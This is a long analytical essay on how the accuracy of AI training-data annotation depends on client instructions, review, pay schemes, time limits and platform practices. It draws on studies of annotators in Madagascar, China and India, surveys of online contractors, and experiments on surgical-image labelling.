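A client can reasonably reply that somebody has to decide which label is correct. A smart speaker, for example, needs a cutoff between a clear command and a mumble. If half the annotators use a strict cutoff and half a lenient one, the model will get contradictory labels for the same sound. Either cutoff might have worked, but mixing them is worse than using one consistently, at least if the product must give one answer.

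The founder of the company in Sofia made much the same argument about a project for a Spanish client, probably for an app that would assess damage to insured cars. Annotators had to outline each scratch or dent and grade its severity. She said that errors usually came from people interpreting the requirements differently, and seldom from laziness. When the outlines became inconsistent, the company called the freelancers into the office and worked through examples with them for a few hours. Even careful annotators can disagree about where a dent ends, but an insurer that pays by severity needs consistent outlines.

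The disabled annotators whom Di Wu studied were unusually good at this kind of consistency. Another part of the team, many of them blind, sorted spoken requests by what the user wanted. "Turn on the AC" is easy to classify, but one short Mandarin sentence could be a question about whether the listener had admitted to liking the speaker, an order to admit it, or a question about whether the listener thought so at all. The annotators often had only a written fragment, without the speaker's tone. The rules for such cases changed almost weekly, and annotators who remembered why an old rule existed could better predict how to apply the new one.

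These annotators also met the developers every week, and the developers often changed the product after hearing what users were asking for. The annotators had been there longer than many of the reviewers and, according to the team's director, understood the developers better. The team outperformed many competitors and became one of the company's main suppliers. Di Wu considers the case an exception, and the client itself judged the team's success. Still, the case suggests that a client can get consistent labels by keeping experienced annotators and talking to them.

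The case for strictness is strongest when an error could hurt somebody. *Annotating with care, for care* (He, 2026) describes Zhang Na, an annotator in a rural county in northwestern China. While checking map data for self-driving cars, she recognised a road sign near her home and realised that a wrong label could send a neighbour down a dangerous road. She said the work required a sense of social responsibility, and she had begun to notice traffic rules and construction sites wherever she walked.

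Her example supports careful checking of roads, but not the same accuracy target for every label. Someone can go to a road and find out whether a car can get through, and a mistake could be deadly. The border of a roadside bush may be a matter of convention, and usually much less depends on it. A single accuracy rate of 99 percent counts both errors equally. It also doesn't distinguish mistakes from real disagreement, which researchers can estimate by having many people relabel the same items.

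### French clients and Malagasy annotators

For *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups to find out how two products were made: a canteen checkout that recognises the food on a tray and a system that detects shoplifters. Annotators in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, labelled the data.

For the canteen checkout, the start-up's staff in Paris drafted a guide to the dishes and their labels. Team leaders in Madagascar discussed it with them and trained the annotators. Annotators took difficult cases to their leaders, who could pass them on to the start-up through a shared chat channel. The leaders started checking the first results an hour or two after work began. The hierarchy resembled the one in Buenos Aires, but an unanswered question could reach the staff who wrote the guide within a working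 day.

The start-up's chief executive admitted that the first version of a guide is often poor and never covers all the unusual cases. The company therefore revises it and asks the annotators to do the work again. It once noticed that diners were leaving their phones on their trays, and asked the annotators to mark the phones so that it could blur them. Until then, leaving the phones unmarked had been correct. A company that recorded every changed label as the annotator's error, as the Indian centres did, would have blamed its staff for a gap in the client's instructions.

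Diners can also correct the checkout when it mistakes one dish for another. The start-up relies on these corrections, which come from people who are outside the chain of command and usually know what they put on their tray. The annotators who sorted faces in Sofia had no such people to correct the labels.

According to Le Ludec and colleagues, annotation accounts for only 1 to 5 percent of the cost of an AI project. The chief executive considered it a low-value task and thought the variety of pictures mattered more to the dataset's quality. The researchers concluded that because the labour is so cheap, nobody in the chain has much incentive to improve how it is done, which may lower the quality of the data.

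The study is part of a larger project in which researchers interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten Malagasy companies and sent a questionnaire to 296 data workers. According to The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions* (2023), most workers earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, while team supervisors earned eight to ten times as much. French clients managed the workforce almost directly and often put foreigners in middle-management jobs. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that this tight control left few such jobs for local people. Annotators who had learned the unusual cases could therefore seldom move into jobs where they would decide them.

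Clients may have good reasons to supervise suppliers closely. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found that French clients turn to these suppliers when they need large amounts of data for longer projects or have particular requirements for quality and confidentiality. The suppliers' founders claim to offer better quality than online platforms. This is partly a sales argument, but a supplier does have an advantage if its staff can ask the client questions.

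### Orders that come in waves

The client also influences accuracy by deciding when to send work. In China, large technology companies have set up labelling centres in poorer inland regions, often in premises that local governments provide for free. For *Global data empires*, Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) studied 11 sites between 2019 and early 2024 and interviewed 192 people, more than half of them annotators or their supervisors. At centres that serve a single technology company, workers earned a base salary of 1,500 yuan a month (about $209) plus a bonus based on output.

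Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* (2026), an essay based on fieldwork by some of the same researchers, describes a centre in a community of people who had moved from mountain villages under an anti-poverty programme. When orders ran out, wages became unstable and workers left. When orders returned, the centre had to recruit and train new people, quality fell and rework increased. To keep workers from leaving, the centre sent them to government-funded training sessions, where they practised basic labelling for 50 yuan a day.

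Long fieldwork can uncover earlier causes of errors that someone who saw only the accuracy rate might blame on careless beginners. The researchers could follow a centre from one wave to the next and hear managers, officials and annotators explain what had happened. Their explanation is also plausible for other centres. A supervisor at one large supplier told Wu and colleagues that people needed half a month of training to label three-dimensional laser scans and another two or three months to become good at it. If they leave during a lull soon afterwards, the supplier gets little benefit from the training.

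We cannot estimate from these studies how many centres go through this cycle. The researchers reached their sites through personal contacts, and Miceli and colleagues chose companies partly because these were the most willing to admit them. We also cannot use Zhang and colleagues' 16 interviews to estimate what share of Chinese annotators lose pay for errors. Even if all 16 had lost pay, they might have worked at unusually strict centres. Estimating how common these practices are would require a much broader sample, chosen without the employers' help.

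One technology company told Wu and colleagues that the centres it ran reached 97 to 98 percent accuracy, well above most of its outside suppliers. The researchers credit frequent communication between the company and its centres. That explanation fits the canteen checkout and smart speaker cases. However, the company was assessing its own centres and may have given its suppliers different tasks.

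At the other extreme, small intermediaries win orders from technology companies and pass them to brokers, who keep looking for towns with cheaper labor. The technology company deals only with the intermediary and doesn't ask who does the work. An annotator at the end of this chain who is unsure whether an SUV counts as a car probably can't reach anyone who knows the answer.

Annotators often lose income over the resulting mistakes. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reported in 2026 that Chinese platforms and companies often pay only after the work has passed a check against preset standards, so people can spend hours on a task and earn nothing. A large supplier in Chongqing, with more than 500 annotators, persuaded its client to accept monthly salaries for the workers instead of payment per label. Its labels for language models needed extensive rework in every batch, which the supplier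 would otherwise have done at its own expense. The client could still decide that a label was wrong, but it also had to pay for the time spent changing it. Wu and colleagues attribute the supplier's bargaining power to its ability to handle complex work. The supplier also had several large clients, whereas a village centre that serves only one company has no other buyer.

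## Surveys, workers' accounts and press investigations of online annotation

The supplier in Chongqing was strong enough to make its client pay for the time spent on rework. People who annotate through online platforms have nobody to negotiate for them. They usually work alone, and after a low score they can lose the fee for a task and access to further tasks. Researchers can't easily spend a summer observing them in person, as Chandhiramowuli did at the Indian centres, so most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, interviews and leaked documents.

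### Approval ratings on Mechanical Turk

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, established many of the rules of online annotation. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then a professor at Princeton, suspected that image-recognition programs needed to learn from millions of labelled pictures instead of tens of thousands. Her students would have taken decades to label that many. Li found thousands of workers on Mechanical Turk to label the pictures for ImageNet, a dataset that revived the field.

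Requesters cannot interview thousands of workers for tasks that pay a few cents, so the platform lets them judge workers by their record. A requester reviews each submitted answer and approves or rejects it. The worker is not paid for a rejected answer, even though the requester has already received the label. Each rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, the share of their submitted tasks that requesters have approved. Requesters can close their tasks to anyone below a chosen rate. The researchers who paid one cent per comparison in 2025, for example, required 95 percent.

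A worker's approval rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Checking a one-cent answer can cost more than the answer itself, so a requester may approve everything without checking it. Another requester may reject correct work because the answer key is wrong, which lowers the worker's approval rate as much as a deserved rejection would.

To stay at 95 percent, a worker needs 19 approvals for every rejection. Suppose requesters have approved 980 of somebody's first 1,000 tasks, and a new requester then rejects a batch of 50. The approval rate falls from 98 percent to

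980 / 1,050 ≈ 93.3 percent

The worker now needs 350 approvals in a row to get back to 95 percent, and has to earn them from requesters who accept a lower approval rate. At a cent per task, the rejected batch was worth 50 cents, much less than the access the worker lost. A sensible worker will therefore avoid unfamiliar requesters and ambiguous tasks, much as the Indian annotator skipped the product that might have been a film or a video game.

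Workers can ask a requester to reverse a rejection, but the requester makes the decision and saves money by refusing. Still, the rating is one of the few cheap ways to keep out people who click at random. (Controlled experiments have measured how much spam gets through anyway.)

### Getting onto a project

Many of the newer platforms recruit professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the firms that find lawyers, programmers, bankers and journalists for AI companies, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more.

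Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 such workers for the feature in The Verge. One of them, whom he calls Katya, applied to Mercor after AI had automated much of the work in her field. Her first interview was an on-camera conversation with an AI system called Melvin. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She later applied for dozens of projects and got three.

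Automated interviews cost a platform very little, and it doesn't pay contractors while they wait for work. It can therefore keep far more people on call than it needs, which makes it easy to replace anyone whose score drops.

Applicants often take the entry test without pay. In *Training large language models on my loved ones’ data*, circe, a research engineer at a company that makes language models, describes the experience of a friend, called R, who was studying mathematics and philosophy at a British university. R spent two unpaid hours on onboarding for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data supplier Scale AI, and then attended an hour-long webinar. This second-hand account of one student's experience can't show how Outlier treats most people, but it is unusually complete, covering the steps from onboarding to removal.

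### What 160 American data workers reported

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The workers help build big technology companies' products, but contractors employ them. One interviewee rates the quality of search results for Google.

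Some employers assign each task an average estimated time, a target much like the average handling time at the Indian centres. More than half of the workers with such a target felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over the job.

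According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, this lack of control lowers output and makes AI systems riskier. Their survey is good evidence that many respondents felt rushed, but it didn't compare labels made under short and long time limits. The workers may be right that rushing causes errors, since they know which checks they skip, but a questionnaire can't measure how many errors result.

Waiting for tasks adds to the pressure on workers. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said their employer paid them for this time. A person who is paid the median of $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid earns about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

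People who have waited that long have a reason to rush once tasks arrive. On one of Katya's projects, managers announced new tasks half an hour in advance, and everyone then worked as fast as they could while a bar on the screen showed how many were left. A worker who spends twice as long on each task gets half as many before the tasks run out. An accuracy score might discourage carelessness, but working faster gets a worker more tasks immediately.

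The 87 percent figure does not reliably describe all American data workers. A union and an advocacy group published the survey to influence policy, and people with complaints were probably more willing to answer. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but that doesn't account for bias from who chose to respond. Answers about unpaid waiting depend less on a person's mood than answers about whether training was adequate, though people with long waits may also have been more likely to take part.

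Press investigations describe similar pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian article based on interviews with ten current and former employees of a firm that rates answers from Google's AI. They described a ten-minute limit on tasks and anxiety about the work. Short time limits therefore affect employees as well as freelancers.

For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, researchers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom worked on language models. They conclude that these firms push pay down to the bare minimum, as other gig companies do. Because the interviews cover several companies and continents, the complaints are less likely to come from one badly run project.

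### Hours that the timer doesn't record

Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, tracks contractors' working time to the second. The company can deduct time the software classifies as unproductive. Contractors who stop typing for a few minutes are asked by message whether they have been working. Data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

A television worker whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues admit on the project's Slack that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. Chris started turning Insightful off while he read the instructions. When he exceeded the target, he stopped the clock and finished the task without pay.

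Suppose a task takes five hours, the target is three and a half, and the contractor earns $50 an hour. A contractor who logs only the target time earns $175, or $35 for each hour worked. The company's records will show that a competent contractor met the target, and a manager may use them to justify keeping the target or lowering it further. Only the contractor can report the missing hour and a half, so interviews are valuable here even if the people who agree to them are unusually dissatisfied.

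Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects continued. He traces part of this to the AI laboratories. A laboratory examines the first batch of data and asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task take longer, so the supplier's original cost estimate is too low. The supplier cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. In the Indian companies, too, annotators bore much of the burden of changed instructions.

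Experts also found it hard to learn what the new instructions meant. Chris complained that when people asked for guidance, a manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." Contractors who judged differently from the client could lose the job. But Katya enjoyed her first project and thought the pay was very good, and other early recruits said Mercor gave them human supervisors who could answer questions.

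### Paid at 85 percent or not at all

Some contractors' pay depends directly on their accuracy. A 2025 investigation by the news site Rest of World found that Kenyans who labelled data for Chinese firms were ranked daily and were paid only if their accuracy was at least 85 percent.

This target is lower than the 95 percent or more that many clients demand, but the penalty for missing it is harsher than in most annotation companies. The Indian annotators who missed a target kept their fixed salary. Under an 85 percent rule, a person who gets 85 of 100 labels right earns the full fee, while a person who gets 84 right earns nothing. If the company uses the rejected batch anyway, it gets 84 correct labels for free. If it throws the batch away, it loses usable data and the worker loses a day's pay.

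A firm could instead pay for each correct label, so that the two workers' earnings differed by about 1 percent. It would still need a minimum accuracy, because someone guessing between two categories would get about half right. But it could stop giving work to people who guess and still pay someone who just missed the target for their correct labels. Paying for those labels matters especially when the score comes from a small sample, because such scores are often inaccurate.

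The daily ranking adds a different kind of pressure because somebody has to come last even if all the labels are good, so a worker can improve and still fall.

### Questions that are too easy

R, the mathematics student, could lose his pay because his work was correct but not difficult enough. He wrote questions that each had a single final answer, and a model tried to produce the reasoning that led to it. R had to find and correct the first wrong line, and the model then continued from his correction. A complete solution usually took three or four corrections. If the model got the question right quickly, Outlier considered it too easy and paid nothing, so R could spend an hour trying out questions without earning anything.

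A laboratory has good reason not to want questions that its model can already answer, but a contractor can't know beforehand which questions those are, and the laboratory or the platform is better able to bear the cost of finding out. Finding questions that the model can't answer also takes longer as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four grading rubrics a week but could produce barely one by late 2025, because the model found the right papers even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages.

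The rule can also fill a dataset with errors. A question whose official answer is wrong will usually count as too hard for the model, since no correct reasoning leads to that answer. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer. If the model solves 80 percent of the 950 sound questions, 190 of them qualify for payment, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions has risen from 5 percent to

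50 / (190 + 50) ≈ 21 percent

If a better model solves 95 percent of the sound questions, only about 48 of them remain, and roughly half of the paid questions are faulty. This happens because the rule removes most of the sound questions and keeps the faulty ones, even though the experts are as careful as before.

This makes review essential. Outlier required other mathematicians on the platform to approve every question and its answer. In this invented example, if reviewers catch 70 percent of the faulty questions and reject no sound ones, 15 faulty questions remain, or about 7 percent of the accepted questions with the weaker model and 24 percent with the stronger one. As models improve, errors may therefore make up a growing share of the questions that the same reviewers accept.

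### Review by other contractors

Half of the tasks R received were reviews of other people's questions. Outlier advertised $50 an hour but paid $25 for reviewing. If he divided his time equally between writing and reviewing, he averaged $37.50 an hour. If a quarter of his writing time also went unpaid because it produced only questions that were too easy, his average fell to $31.25.

It is odd that reviewing pays less than writing questions, since a reviewer has to understand the mathematics well enough to find a mistake the author missed. The reason may be that checking a question takes less time than inventing one the model gets wrong. Even so, a good mathematician who can choose between the two jobs will prefer to write, which leaves reviewing to people with fewer options.

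According to circe, Outlier forbids data workers from talking to each other on the platform. This may help stop contractors from agreeing to approve each other's questions, and it keeps their judgements independent. It also prevents an author from explaining an unusual but valid solution to a reviewer who has misunderstood it. By contrast, the Indian annotators could turn their screens towards a neighbour, and the Malagasy team leaders shared a chat channel with the client.

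Expert projects often have several such layers. In Dzieza's account, some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and a third group uses them to grade chatbots' answers. These workers seldom know who the client is or what the data is for. A reviewer in this position can check whether a rubric follows the written instructions, but not whether the instructions suit the client's purpose.

### Removal without an explanation

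R's work ended when Outlier told him it had deactivated his account and was "unable to provide specific details regarding the nature of the violation." On DataAnnotation, the platform run by Surge AI, workers may get no message. They log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death." One man, who had been teaching voice models to respond with suitable emotion, found that the support button no longer worked. He wondered whether he had worked too much or his quality had slipped.

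Platforms have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because a spammer who knew which check had caught them could avoid it with a new account. But an honest contractor who isn't told can't correct a misunderstanding or learn from a mistake, and the platform won't find out if its check was wrong.

Many removals of annotators have nothing to do with the quality of their work. circe notes that Elon Musk's xAI dismissed 500 general annotators on one Friday night in September 2025. In early November, Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people had been tagging videos for $21 an hour, citing "scope changes." It soon invited them back to do the same job for $16, which suggests that it did not consider their labels poor.

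The new project had no support channels, and contractors could no longer send each other private messages. Some didn't know whether they had to repeat the entry assessments. Mercor told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time," and that many complaints came from people who expected it to resemble a full-time job. This describes the contract fairly but doesn't explain why contractors had nobody to ask about the instructions.

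Dismissals for poor work and for lack of demand can look the same from outside, so workers' reports are weak evidence of why a platform dismissed them. The reports are much stronger evidence that the platform gave no reason, particularly when the worker has kept the dismissal message.

R had no way to appeal. He said Outlier answered his messages within a minute and that the replies came from AI bots. circe proposes that platforms warn people before cutting them off and offer a fair review afterwards. A platform could give the disputed work to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict, which wouldn't reveal how it detects cheating. It would have to pay for the reviewer's time, but it would learn how often its removals were mistaken.

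Workers have also looked for help in software tools and lawsuits. Saiph Savage's laboratory at Northeastern University built browser extensions that let data workers communicate and share how long tasks take, so that they can avoid the worst ones. In three class actions, plaintiffs accuse Mercor of treating people as independent contractors while controlling them like employees. If a court agreed, it might award them unpaid wages, but it wouldn't necessarily give anyone a way to contest a bad score.

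### Trainers who use chatbots

Contractors who can't finish a task in the allotted time can turn to a chatbot for help. A retail expert on one of Mercor's projects had to invent requests that a chatbot couldn't fulfil. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request that they couldn't fulfil, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

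Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September report for the news site 404 Media. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time." Another admitted using AI and supplied an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

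People who admit to breaking a rule, at the risk of losing work, are fairly credible about their own conduct, but their accounts don't show how common it is. Cox reports that the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, so the "tons" of people one contractor described as caught could be a small percentage.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tried to measure chatbot use among paid survey takers. In 250 responses across a series of surveys, they found signs of it in fewer than 10 percent of those from Prolific, a platform used mainly by academic researchers, and more than 80 percent of those from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier experiment, researchers estimated that a chatbot had written about a third of the summaries they bought from online workers. The samples are too small to give a precise rate for any platform, and writing a survey answer differs from annotation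 tasks such as drawing a box or choosing between two replies. But the difference between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is large enough to show that the choice of platform matters.

Requesters have good reasons to be strict about annotators' use of language models. Mercor told Cox that clients hire its experts for their own judgement, that its contracts prohibit the use of language models, and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. A laboratory that pays a lawyer to find a chatbot's mistakes gets little for its money if another chatbot does the work, especially if both chatbots make the same mistakes.

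Some contractors don't try to give good ratings. A fourth person told Cox they chose chatbot responses at random or deliberately picked the worst, partly to sabotage the models. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating responses too.

It can make a considerable difference to a single comparison. In the earlier example, a majority of three annotators, each 90 percent accurate, was right 97.2 percent of the time. If one of them chooses at random, the majority is right when both careful annotators are, or when they disagree and the random choice happens to be correct:

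0.81 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.90

The requester has paid three people for labels that are only as accurate as one person's. If the third person recognises the better answer 90 percent of the time and deliberately picks the other, accuracy falls to about 83 percent. A few test items with one obviously bad answer would probably expose someone who does this consistently. They would be less useful against a contractor who relies on a chatbot, since the chatbot would pass them easily.

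### How reviewers identify chatbot text

According to the documents that Cox obtained, reviewers, who are also contractors, must not use AI-detection programs because "they are not reliable." They also must not use AI for their own work, including the writing aid Grammarly and automatic translation. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very quick completion, and are instructed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not tell suspected workers what raised the suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

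The rules against detection programs and against relying on a single clue are sensible, but human reviewers also make mistakes, and some of the signs also appear in honest work. An experienced contractor may finish quickly, particularly when managers have been asking everyone to hurry, and a professional writer may like dashes. Contractors often post examples on Slack and ask whether AI wrote them. One told Cox that "usually the answer is yes," but colleagues who agree that a text looks artificial may all be wrong.

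Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of contractors who use chatbots and wrongly accuse 5 percent of those who don't. The share of accusations that are wrong depends heavily on how common chatbot use is.

| Contractors who use chatbots, out of 1,000 | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 800 | 640 | 10 | 1.5% |

The two rows roughly match the rates that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. A procedure that works tolerably well where most people cheat could be quite unfair where few do. Real reviewers may do better or worse than assumed here, and a company can find out only by testing them on texts whose origin it knows.

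Confirmed cases of honest contractors losing work over supposed AI use are hard to find. This is only slightly reassuring, because contractors who don't know what made their work look suspicious will struggle to prove they wrote it. R's message didn't specify the violation, so even he can't say whether Outlier suspected him of using AI.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys requesters, in this case researchers, about what made them suspect chatbot use, how reliable their detection tools were and what they did with the suspect data. Their answers measure suspected use, which may be higher or lower than actual use. The questionnaire also asks whether they used generative AI to fill it in.

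Monitoring software offers more direct evidence. A forum post by Infrapink quotes a New Scientist article about a worker at Outlier who had secretly used AI himself and was then promoted to a role that involved catching others who did. He searched random screenshots of workers' desktops for signs of AI models, while management wavered between tolerating their use and banning it. Another worker quoted there said that only the "sloppiest" users get caught, because a chatbot will leave out the usual signs if asked. The quotations are second-hand, but they agree with the retail expert's account of how she disguised her text.

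A screenshot of an open chatbot is better evidence of chatbot use than a dash in the text, but it doesn't show what the person used the chatbot for, and someone could avoid the check by using a second computer. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can distinguish typing from pasting, although a determined person could still retype a chatbot's answer. They also recommend writing instructions and questions that trip up AI systems.

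Preventing chatbot use may not produce better data. When Xu and Malkin tried measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste, chatbot use fell, but the quality of the answers did not necessarily improve. Someone who used a chatbot to save time may write a hasty answer without one. Even if a ban had worked, the retail expert would still have had only three and a half hours for a task that originally had eight.

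## Controlled experiments on review, instructions, pay and test items

A client who adds a reviewer often also rewrites the guideline or moves the deadline, and then can't tell which change affected the labels. Researchers can separate the effects of these changes by making one at a time. They can also use images whose correct labels they already have to count the mistakes that a company's reviewers overlook.

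For *Quality Assured*, the largest of these experiments on review, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) had annotators outline surgical instruments in video frames from keyhole operations. They collected 57,648 labelled images from 216 annotators and 34 reviewers at four annotation companies, and from 708 workers on Mechanical Turk. A software firm sent the orders to the companies among its ordinary projects, so that they were less likely to notice the experiment and assign their best people. The firm also saved each label as it was before review, a version that clients normally never see.

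### How closely two outlines match

Two careful people hardly ever draw exactly the same outline, so it makes little sense to call every difference an error. The researchers used the Dice score, which measures how much of two areas overlaps:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (annotator's area + reference area)

Suppose an instrument covers 100 pixels in the reference, the annotator's outline covers 120, and the two share 90. The score is 180 / 220, or about 0.82. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that don't overlap score 0.

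The same slip lowers the score more on a small object than on a large one. If an annotator draws a square one pixel too far to the right, the score is 0.90 for a square of 10 by 10 pixels and 0.99 for one of 100 by 100 pixels. A client who sets one minimum score for objects of all sizes therefore requires annotators to draw small objects more precisely than large ones.

Rädsch and colleagues also counted severe errors, in which the annotator missed an instrument altogether or outlined something that wasn't one.

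### What the reviewers changed

The annotators worked from one of three guidelines, which had 168 words, 446 words, and 961 words with pictures. Reviewers had the same guideline as the annotators, checked every image and corrected the outlines themselves.

Review did little to raise the median Dice score with the shortest guideline. With the other two guidelines, the median stayed the same at two companies and rose by less than 2 percent at the other two. These are small improvements from a step that managers consider essential and that the Indian companies credited with much of their 98 percent accuracy after three checks.

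The median is a rather poor measure of review, though. Even with the shortest guideline, the companies' typical median was 0.93 before anyone checked the work, so review could do little to improve an ordinary outline. Review is most useful for bad labels, and the share of severe errors is a better measure of those. The table gives this share before and after review.

| Company | Short text | Longer text | Longer text with pictures |
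|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

Reviewers at Companies 2 and 3 removed about a third of the severe errors when they had the longer text, though the median does not show this reduction. In theory, repeated review can reduce errors only to a certain level, but with the short text, reviewers at Company 2 added more severe errors than they removed in a single round.

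At Company 1, reviewers changed the labels on about a third of images, with almost no effect on severe errors. Company 4's reviewers changed only one image in ten, yet its labels were clearly better than Company 1's under both of the longer guidelines. A client who judges suppliers by how many labels their reviewers correct could easily choose the worse one.

Averaged over the four companies, review left the rate of severe errors at about 20 percent with the short instructions, but cut it from 19 to 15.5 percent with the longer ones. Reviewers may need a written rule to check against. The short instructions didn't mention captions or coloured shapes laid over the picture, for example, so reviewers had to guess how to handle them, just as annotators had. This explanation is tentative because the whole improvement comes from two companies and a handful of reviewers.

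The guideline mattered more than the review. At every company, unreviewed labels made with the pictures had fewer severe errors (about 12 percent on average) than reviewed labels made with the short text (about 20 percent). A client who can afford only one improvement should improve the guideline, as Rädsch and colleagues also recommend.

### Dark and overlapping instruments

Reviewers were more likely to improve an outline if the instrument was too dark, crossed another instrument or lay partly behind something else. Blood and reflections made no clear difference, but smoke in front of an instrument did. The researchers found this by comparing images with and without these difficulties, after the four companies had each labelled all 4,050 frames twice with the picture guideline.

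Rädsch and colleagues suggest training a program to find such images and sending mainly those to reviewers. This would suit a reviewer who otherwise has to get through 250 images a day. Before trying this, a company should check whether reviewers also damage more outlines in these images. The analysis counted any rise in the score, however small, as an improvement, and it grouped unchanged outlines with damaged ones. Reviewers may simply edit dark images more often, which could improve more outlines but also damage more.

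### How far one image task generalises

The experiment compares labels before and after correction, so it doesn't show how labels would differ at a company without reviewers. The annotators knew that a reviewer would check their work, and they might have been less careful from the start if they had expected no check.

The experiment also left out much of what reviewers do in the companies that ethnographers visited. Reviewers there send faulty labels back, and good ones explain the mistake, as the senior colleague in Bangalore did with the two watches. Any benefit from this would appear in later labels, which the experiment didn't include. The researchers declined to answer questions about the guideline, to keep the comparison fair. In ordinary work, a reviewer who spots an ambiguous case can ask the client about it, and the answer may prevent hundreds of errors.

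The effect of review may also depend on the task. An instrument in a photograph is either there or not, and a second person can see it as well as the first. Reviewers might do better on work that is easy to get wrong but easy to verify, such as a sum in a worked solution, and worse on chatbot comparisons, which are partly a matter of taste. Three successive checks could also achieve more than the single check in this experiment, although the results for Companies 1 and 4 give little reason to expect it.

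Reviewers may also do better with a narrower job. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* describes a procedure by Su and colleagues in which one person draws a box around one object, another verifies that box, and a third checks only whether any object still lacks a box. Boxes correctly covered 97.9 percent of the images, though that figure has no comparison group.

I still expect the main lesson to apply elsewhere, because a company that has never compared its labels before and after review doesn't know what effect its reviewers have.

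### Spam from workers with good records

Rädsch and colleagues found that about 20 percent of the annotated images from Mechanical Turk were spam, which they define as deliberately poor work by somebody who only wants the payment. The annotation companies delivered no spam. Spammers got through on Mechanical Turk even though the researchers admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98 percent and more than 5,000 approved tasks. Other researchers usually require 95 percent and 100 tasks.

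An engineer checked every image for spam, and the researchers also used working time where they had it. Somebody who finished in 17 seconds can't have read the instructions. But intent is hard to infer from a bad outline, so the 20 percent may include some confused workers as well as dishonest ones.

The platform workers also had less reason to study the guideline, which is 961 words long and takes about four minutes to read. Each of them labelled only four images, while each company annotator labelled 72. The two groups also used different software. The experiment therefore compares two ways of buying labels, and the difference in results may have little to do with the annotators themselves.

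The companies charged between 24.5 and 81.5 percent of what the same work cost on Mechanical Turk, even though they also paid reviewers. At least for outlines, this contradicts the buyers who told Wang and colleagues that platforms were the cheap option. Two people who then worked at understand.ai, an annotation company, funded part of the research. That is a reason for some caution about the cost result, which favors annotation companies, though the finding about review does not.

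### Pictures in the guideline

An earlier paper by the same group, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), looks more closely at the guidelines, using 14,040 images labelled by 156 company annotators and the 708 Mechanical Turk workers. The two papers share most of this material, so they don't confirm each other independently.

The researchers first surveyed professional annotators at five companies and kept 298 careful responses. Annotators named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating (50 percent) and poor images (45 percent). They also expected detailed text to help.

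In the experiment, lengthening the written guideline from 168 to 446 words mostly didn't reduce severe errors, which rose by a median of 0.4 percent across the five providers. One provider made 32 percent fewer severe errors and another made 15 percent more. With the picture guideline, severe errors fell at all five providers, by between 14 and 52 percent compared with the longer text. The gains came mainly on difficult images. Once annotators had found an instrument, the pictures made no significant difference to how well they traced it.

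The pictures may not explain the whole improvement, because that guideline also had twice as many words as the one before. They are still the more likely cause, since an earlier addition of 278 words had made no difference. Every provider also received the guidelines in the same order, at least ten days apart and with new annotators each time. Using new annotators prevented people from carrying knowledge over, but chance differences between the groups could account for part of the effect.

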